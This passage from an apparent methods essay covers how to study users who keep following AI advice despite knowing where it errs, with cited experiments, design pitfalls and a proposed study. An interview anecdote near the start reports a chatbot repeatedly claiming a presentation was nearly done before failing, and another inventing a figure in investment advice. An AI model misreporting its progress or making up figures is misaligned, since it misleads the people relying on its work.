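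One participant, a business owner the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her to leave a religious cult. A medical student, Sal, noticed only after a long exchange that a key figure in some investment advice was made up. The discovery did not make him more cautious: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A salesman, Teddy, was willing to use output that had a small chance of being wrong if the consequences of an error were minor.

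A quiz would show that these people expect errors, and a record of their use would show that they keep using chatbots anyway. They would not regard this as a failure to act on what they know. Whether the gains outweighed the errors is harder to tell. The researchers recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots because of their errors. They did not count the errors or measure the gains, and they note that some of the gains may be illusory. Most of the users' remarks also showed only that they knew chatbots make mistakes, not that they knew where. Dagmar, a participant who used chatbots for translation in her legal practice, said that wrong results could be so believable that she found them hard to tell from right ones.

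Some users put up with errors for the opposite of Rhonda's reasons. Lila kept asking a chatbot to revise the same work emails and believed that whatever it wrote was much better than anything she could write. If she was wrong, she misjudged her own ability and lost time without gaining a benefit.

To tell whether a user is making a sensible trade or a mistake, a researcher has to find out how much the user values the saved effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured something similar with 76 people. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how many credits people would give up for the easier task. Participants valued an explanation that highlighted the route about 19 credits more than a written one.

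The same method works for a failure region. At 10 cents for each right answer, the user in the running example earns an extra 2 cents on average by answering a sport question herself. She is right to follow the AI if she would want at least 5 cents for the effort of answering, but she is making a mistake if she would do it for 1 cent.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, and a single test seldom separates them. A topic label may both remind a user of the lesson and help her recognise the question. Higher pay changes the behaviour of people who save effort out of habit and of people who have weighed the errors and accepted them. Researchers therefore need to combine several measurements. The table shows the results to expect from users who can correctly state that the AI gets half of the sport questions right but often follow its answers to them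 anyway.

| Why they follow the AI on sport | Expected pattern of results |
|---|---|
| They do not recognise sport questions | They sort the questions badly by topic, and they follow the AI on sport less often when each question carries a label. |
| They do not think of what they know | They sort the questions well, and they follow the AI less often when they have just estimated its chance of being right. |
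| They save effort | Reminders change little. They follow the AI less often when right answers pay more, or when they have already worked out an answer of their own. |
| The AI's answer persuades them | They give the AI a low chance of being right before they see its answer and a high one afterwards. Hiding the explanation reduces the difference. |
| They underrate themselves | They put their own accuracy on sport below the AI's, and they follow it less often after learning their true score. |
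| They hold the belief weakly | They give a wide range for the AI's accuracy. More examples of its errors change their decisions, and repeating the lesson does not. |
| They accept the errors | Labels and reminders change nothing. They ask more for answering a question themselves than the extra accuracy would earn them, and they make the same choice again after seeing what it cost. |

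## How the design of a study can create or hide a gap

A researcher may find that users know the AI is weak on sport but follow it there anyway, and still be wrong about the gap, because the study itself can change what users know, what they do, or who stays in the sample. Most of these flaws bias the result in a predictable direction, and most are easy to avoid before data collection begins.

### Asking before the task or after it

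Quizzing users about the AI's errors also reminds them of those errors. Suppose user A answers "How often is the AI right about sport?" just before the test, and the question lowers his switching rate on sport from 60% to 30%. He then loses 1.2 points on sport instead of 2.4, so the study will understate how much knowledge he leaves unused in ordinary life, where nobody quizzes him first.

Asking users about the AI's errors after the task lets the task influence their answers. User A normally gives the AI's answer to 16 of the 20 sport questions. He may then tell the researcher that the AI is fairly good at sport, to make sense of his choices, and the measured gap will shrink. But if users see the right answers as they go, the study can overstate the gap. A user who discovers only during the test that the AI is bad at sport will say so at the end, and the researcher will conclude that she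 knew it all along. This is a real risk, because people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues adjusted to the quality of an assistant's advice only when they learned the right answers.

Political scientists face the same choice when they ask voters about a subject and also show them a message on it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, point out that asking first can change how voters react to the message, while asking later can let the message change their answers, so nobody can observe both undisturbed in the same person. They illustrate this with an experiment in Kenya by Horowitz and Klaus on whether campaign speeches about land appeal more to voters who feel insecure about their own land. Horowitz and Klaus asked a random part of the sample about land before the speech and the rest after it. In both groups,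 the speech seemed to work better on insecure voters, but the difference was statistically significant only when the groups were combined.

Two studies that Blackwell and colleagues cite found that the order made little difference. Order may matter more with AI advice, since early, paid questions changed how often people switched to the least accurate AI in the game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues. To measure the quiz's effect as a reminder, a researcher can randomly assign a third of users to take it first, a third to take it last, and a third to skip it.

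The order of the AI's mistakes matters too, though perhaps not much. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 359 people to check boxes that an AI had supposedly drawn around faces in 40 blurred photographs. The AI was right on 60% of the photographs for everyone, but its errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly spread, depending on the group. On hard photographs with a misplaced box, people's final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% if they had seen its errors early and by 24% otherwise. Their ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness hardly differed (3.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale). Comparing ratings with behaviour would therefore show a small mismatch caused only by the order of the photographs. Shuffling the cases separately for each user prevents this.

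Differences in question difficulty can similarly distort the results. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* cites earlier research finding that people think less of an AI that fails on easy items than of one that fails on hard ones. If the sport questions are easy, users may avoid the AI there because its mistakes look foolish, and they will seem to be applying what they know about its errors. The questions inside and outside the region should therefore be about equally hard.

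### Sorting people by their quiz scores

Comparing users who did well on the quiz with users who did badly, or dropping those who failed, mixes up the effect of knowledge with the effects of attention and ability.

Suppose half of the participants are attentive. Of these, 90% pass the quiz, against 30% of the others. Attentive people are also more careful with the AI: 60% of them use it selectively, following it in some kinds of case and not in others, while only 20% of the rest do. The lesson itself changes nobody's behaviour. Out of 100 people who took it:

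| | Attentive | Inattentive | Use the AI selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the quiz | 45 | 15 | 50% |
| Failed the quiz | 5 | 35 | 25% |
| All | 50 | 50 | 40% |

People who passed are twice as likely to use the AI selectively as people who failed, even though the lesson had no effect. The lead of Mozannar's workers who wrote good rules may be partly the same kind of difference. If the researcher drops those who failed from the taught group and compares the remaining 60 people with an untaught group that took no quiz, 50% of the taught group use the AI selectively against 40% of the untaught group, a false effect of 10 points. Teaching then seems to change behaviour, so the gap between knowing and acting looks smaller than it is.

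Giving the untaught group the same quiz and dropping the people who fail it, too, does not solve the problem. Without the lesson, perhaps 40% of attentive people and 30% of the others would pass. The untaught people who remain would then use the AI selectively 43% of the time, which still leaves a false effect of 7 points.

Dropping participants who fail a check on what they read can bias a comparison even when the groups fail at similar rates. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment on support for nuclear strikes with about 2,700 people. In two of the groups, 6.4% and 7.5% failed the check, but women made up 25% of the failures in one group and 64% in the other, so dropping everyone who failed would have removed different kinds of people from each. The bias can strengthen or weaken a finding,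 and in the original survey, dropping people seems to have weakened the main one.

Aronow and colleagues recommend screening for attention before random assignment, when it can do no harm, and then analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to. In the example, this gives the right answer, 40% in both groups. A researcher who wants the effect only among people who would pass can estimate only a range, because nobody knows which untaught people those are. The 60 untaught people who would have passed might include all 40 selective users (67%) or none (0%), so the effect could be anything from −17 to +50 points.

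A quiz also misclassifies people, which distorts the result when researchers estimate a lesson's effect on those who took it in by dividing the average effect on everyone by the share who passed. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed a trial in which Americans read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. Readers got each question right about 82% of the time, but only 66% got all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that 84% had taken in the tips. Dividing by 66% instead of 84% makes the tips look about 27% more effective. Their estimate of 84% depends on assuming that, among people who took in the tips, a slip on one question is unrelated to a slip on another, and that lucky guesses are likewise unrelated among people who did not. The method requires at least three separate questions.

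Dropouts can also distort the comparison between groups. In the experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 91 of the 840 people who entered dropped out. Of those who left during the briefing pages, 25 and 17 were in the two groups that studied strategies, against 10 or 11 in each of the other three. The people who finished these longer lessons may have been more patient to begin with. To see how far the dropouts could have moved the result, the researchers trimmed the comparison groups, removing the ten highest-scoring of 155 people and then, separately, the ten lowest. Lessons of equal length would have made this check less necessary.

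### Rules left on the screen

The workers whom Mozannar and colleagues taught in 2021 could see their own rules while they decided, so forgetting cannot explain their mistakes. For the same reason, the study probably understates the gap for people who read a guide once and close it. A study can overstate the gap if users take the quiz with the lesson in front of them and then make decisions from memory. They can answer the quiz by looking at the lesson, so if they later forget it, they seem to be ignoring something they know.

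In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had an AI's help, and one group also saw, with each case, how often the AI had been right about similar people. Participants who saw this figure, or the AI's confidence in its prediction, were better at judging when to follow the AI. This shows that people can use such a figure when they can see it, but not that they could say a week later which kinds of people the AI misjudges. Participants also learned whether they had been right after each of 50 decisions, so even those who saw only the AI's predictions had a chance to learn its weaknesses, which may have made the extra information look less useful than it was.

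A researcher can test what users remember by hiding the rules from a random half of them and testing again later. The wait should probably be at least two weeks. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a proposal for teaching people to resist misleading AI output, notes that the effects of similar training against misinformation weaken after about 13 days without a refresher.

### Groups that differ in more than one way

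Several experiments changed two things at once. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, the longer video may have tired or engaged people regardless of what it taught. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the higher pay for decisions may have narrowed any gap between decisions and predictions.

In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Seeing the answer may have helped them judge it, so the comparison may understate the effect of the lessons.

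Behzad and colleagues randomly assigned people to the four groups that had an AI, but recruited the group without one in a separate batch. Any difference between that group and the others could come from who happened to be online at the time. This does not affect the comparisons among the four AI groups.

To remove a difference in length, researchers can give the comparison group an equally long lesson on something else, such as how the AI works. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* similarly calls for one group that learns only facts and another that learns nothing. When two features both matter, researchers can vary them independently. For example, they can teach half of the users, then show the AI's answer to half of the taught users and half of the untaught users. Comparing the four groups separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of seeing the answer.

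### Testing on both sides of the failure region

A lesson about an AI's errors can make people warier of everything it says. Suppose a user in the running example switches to the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements on every topic before a lesson about sport, and in 40% on every topic after it. Her accuracy on the sport questions rises from 56% to 62%, and a researcher who tested only those would conclude that she had learned the lesson and acted on it. But on the other 80 questions she gets about 62 right instead of 67, so her total falls from 78.4 to 74.8. The difference between her switching rates inside and outside the region is zero both before and after the lesson.

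Something like this may have happened in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study of 234 people. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice, with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. They judged ten reviews, did an exercise on eight more, and then judged another ten. For three of the four groups, the exercise was a kind of debugging in which they corrected the highlighting, said whether the AI's advice was right, and found out how they had done. One of these groups saw the AI's worst performances first. The fourth group judged the eight reviews without feedback.

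| | All debugging groups, before | After | Worst performances first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Switching rate | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| RAIR (switching to correct advice) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| RSR (resisting wrong advice) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The exercise was meant to help people tell good advice from bad, but they became less willing to take good advice and no better at refusing bad advice. In the group that saw the worst first, a test with only bad advice would have shown a slight improvement, from 0.59 to 0.61, and missed the much larger loss on good advice.

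The errors in the exercise followed no pattern, so it could teach people that the AI fails but not where. Half of the AI's advice in the exercise was wrong, compared with two in ten in the test, which gave people a reason to trust it less than they should. They already underestimated it, judging that it had been right on about 6 reviews in ten before the exercise and 5.9 after, when the true figure was 8.

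The evidence that the exercise caused the decline is weaker than the table suggests. Only the fall in accuracy held up in the follow-up tests, and the change did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the group without feedback. Sessions averaged 51 minutes instead of the planned 30, so fatigue may explain some of the decline. The researchers also excluded 90 of their 324 recruits for failing attention checks. The four remaining groups were nearly equal in size (57 to 60), but the kinds of people who stayed may still have differed between them.

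Other kinds of training have also produced general wariness. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training increased their resistance to persuasion by an AI equally, whether its purpose was ethical or manipulative. The ten tips that Nakamura and Imai studied lowered belief in false headlines by 0.23 points on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.06, so the effect was mostly better discernment but partly general wariness.

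*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips on spotting AI-generated pictures improved people's judgement without making them doubt real photographs. Earlier training had made people too suspicious, possibly because it included no real pictures. A lesson on where an AI fails should therefore include cases that the AI gets right, and so should the test. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their AI was almost always wrong, so their results may not hold for an AI that is usually right.

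### Telling users one error rate and testing them at another

Wrong advice is rare in a good system, so researchers often add more of it to have enough errors to study. This can make sensible behaviour look like a mistake. Suppose users in the running example learn that the AI is right on 90% of questions outside sport and 50% on sport, but the researcher selects questions so that it is right on only half of them, both in sport and outside it. A user who applies the lesson perfectly will follow the AI outside sport and be right on 50% of those questions, where she would have got 70% alone. Her total will be 54, against 70 alone, and the study will record severe over-reliance. If she receives feedback, she may notice the poor advice and stop following it, and then she will seem to have ignored the lesson.

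von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, show how much the choice of cases can matter. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two AI tools. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other mostly on dengue patients. On a large set of test cases, the tools were right 82% and 73% of the time. Participants saw 60 cases with each tool, and the researchers chose them so that both were right on exactly 30.

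| | Balanced tool | Tool trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The tools were equally accurate, so the pattern of errors alone changed how people relied on them. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the second tool's bias towards dengue and stopped taking its advice, even when it was right.

The low RAIR may also partly reflect people acting on what they had read about the diseases. Nobody told the participants how accurate the tools were, but they did read that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was "very rare", with six locally acquired cases in Europe. In the test, however, dengue was about as common as the other two diseases with the balanced tool and more common with the other tool. A participant who believed the description had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but whenever the patient did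 have dengue, she would count as under-relying on correct advice.

A researcher can collect enough errors without this distortion by adding more sport questions, while keeping the AI right on half of them and on 90% of the other questions. Any overall accuracy figure that users receive then has to match the new mix. Behzad and colleagues told participants that their AI was right on 80% of cases, which matched its accuracy in both the practice and the test.

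### A recommended design

The following design for the running example avoids most of these problems. The test has 60 questions, 30 on sport and 30 on other topics. The two sets are equally hard, and each user sees the questions in a different random order. The AI is right on 15 of the sport questions and 27 of the others. A user who scores 70% alone would also score 70% by always following the AI, but 80% by following it only outside sport. Using knowledge of the region therefore adds 10 points, compared with 4 in the original test, which makes unused knowledge easier to detect.

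The researcher recruits about 480 people and gives them attention checks and 20 practice questions without the AI. Anyone who is not paying attention leaves at this stage. The rest go at random into one of three equal groups, whose lessons take the same time:

- *General lesson*: how the AI works, and that it is right on 70% of the questions in this test.
- *Region lesson*: that it is right on 50% of sport questions and 90% of the others, with examples of right and wrong answers from both.
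- *Region lesson with notes*: the same, plus a note beside each test question giving its topic and the AI's accuracy on that topic.

Within each group, a random third takes the quiz before the test, a third takes it afterwards, and a third never takes it. The quiz mixes sport with other topics and asks users how likely the AI is to answer each question correctly, and how likely they are to do so themselves. In the test, everyone answers alone, sees the AI's answer and may then switch. Each right answer earns the same bonus, nobody learns the right answers until the study is over, and the software records whether users look anything up. Two weeks later, users answer 30 new questions without notes.

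The main measure is the switching rate outside sport minus the switching rate on sport. The researcher also records accuracy, and fixes the comparisons in advance:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Region lesson against general lesson: difference in switching rates, counting everyone as assigned | Whether learning where the AI fails changes decisions |
| Region lesson with notes against the same lesson without | How much users lose by forgetting the lesson or not recognising sport questions |
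| Quiz first against no quiz: switching on sport | How strongly the quiz reminds users |
| Quiz first against quiz last: stated beliefs | How far doing the task changes what users say |
| Average belief score of the quiz-first users minus average actual score of the no-quiz users, both with the region lesson | The average cost of not acting on beliefs |

The last comparison works around the problem that Blackwell and colleagues identified. The quiz-first users state their beliefs before the task can affect them, and the no-quiz users make their decisions without a reminder. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their scores estimates the gap without either measurement affecting the other. This estimate applies only to users as a whole. To learn which individuals ignored what they knew, a researcher has to use the quiz-last users and accept that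 the task may have affected their answers.

With 160 people in each lesson group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the main measure, if users' true differences in switching have a standard deviation of about 25 points. Comparisons that use only a third of a group, or about 53 people on each side, are much less precise. The study would probably not detect a reminder effect smaller than 15 points. However, 53 people on each side would be enough to detect a loss the size of user A's on this test, which would be 3.6 right answers on sport and 1.8 on the other questions, for a total of 5.4 out of 60, or 9 points in 100.
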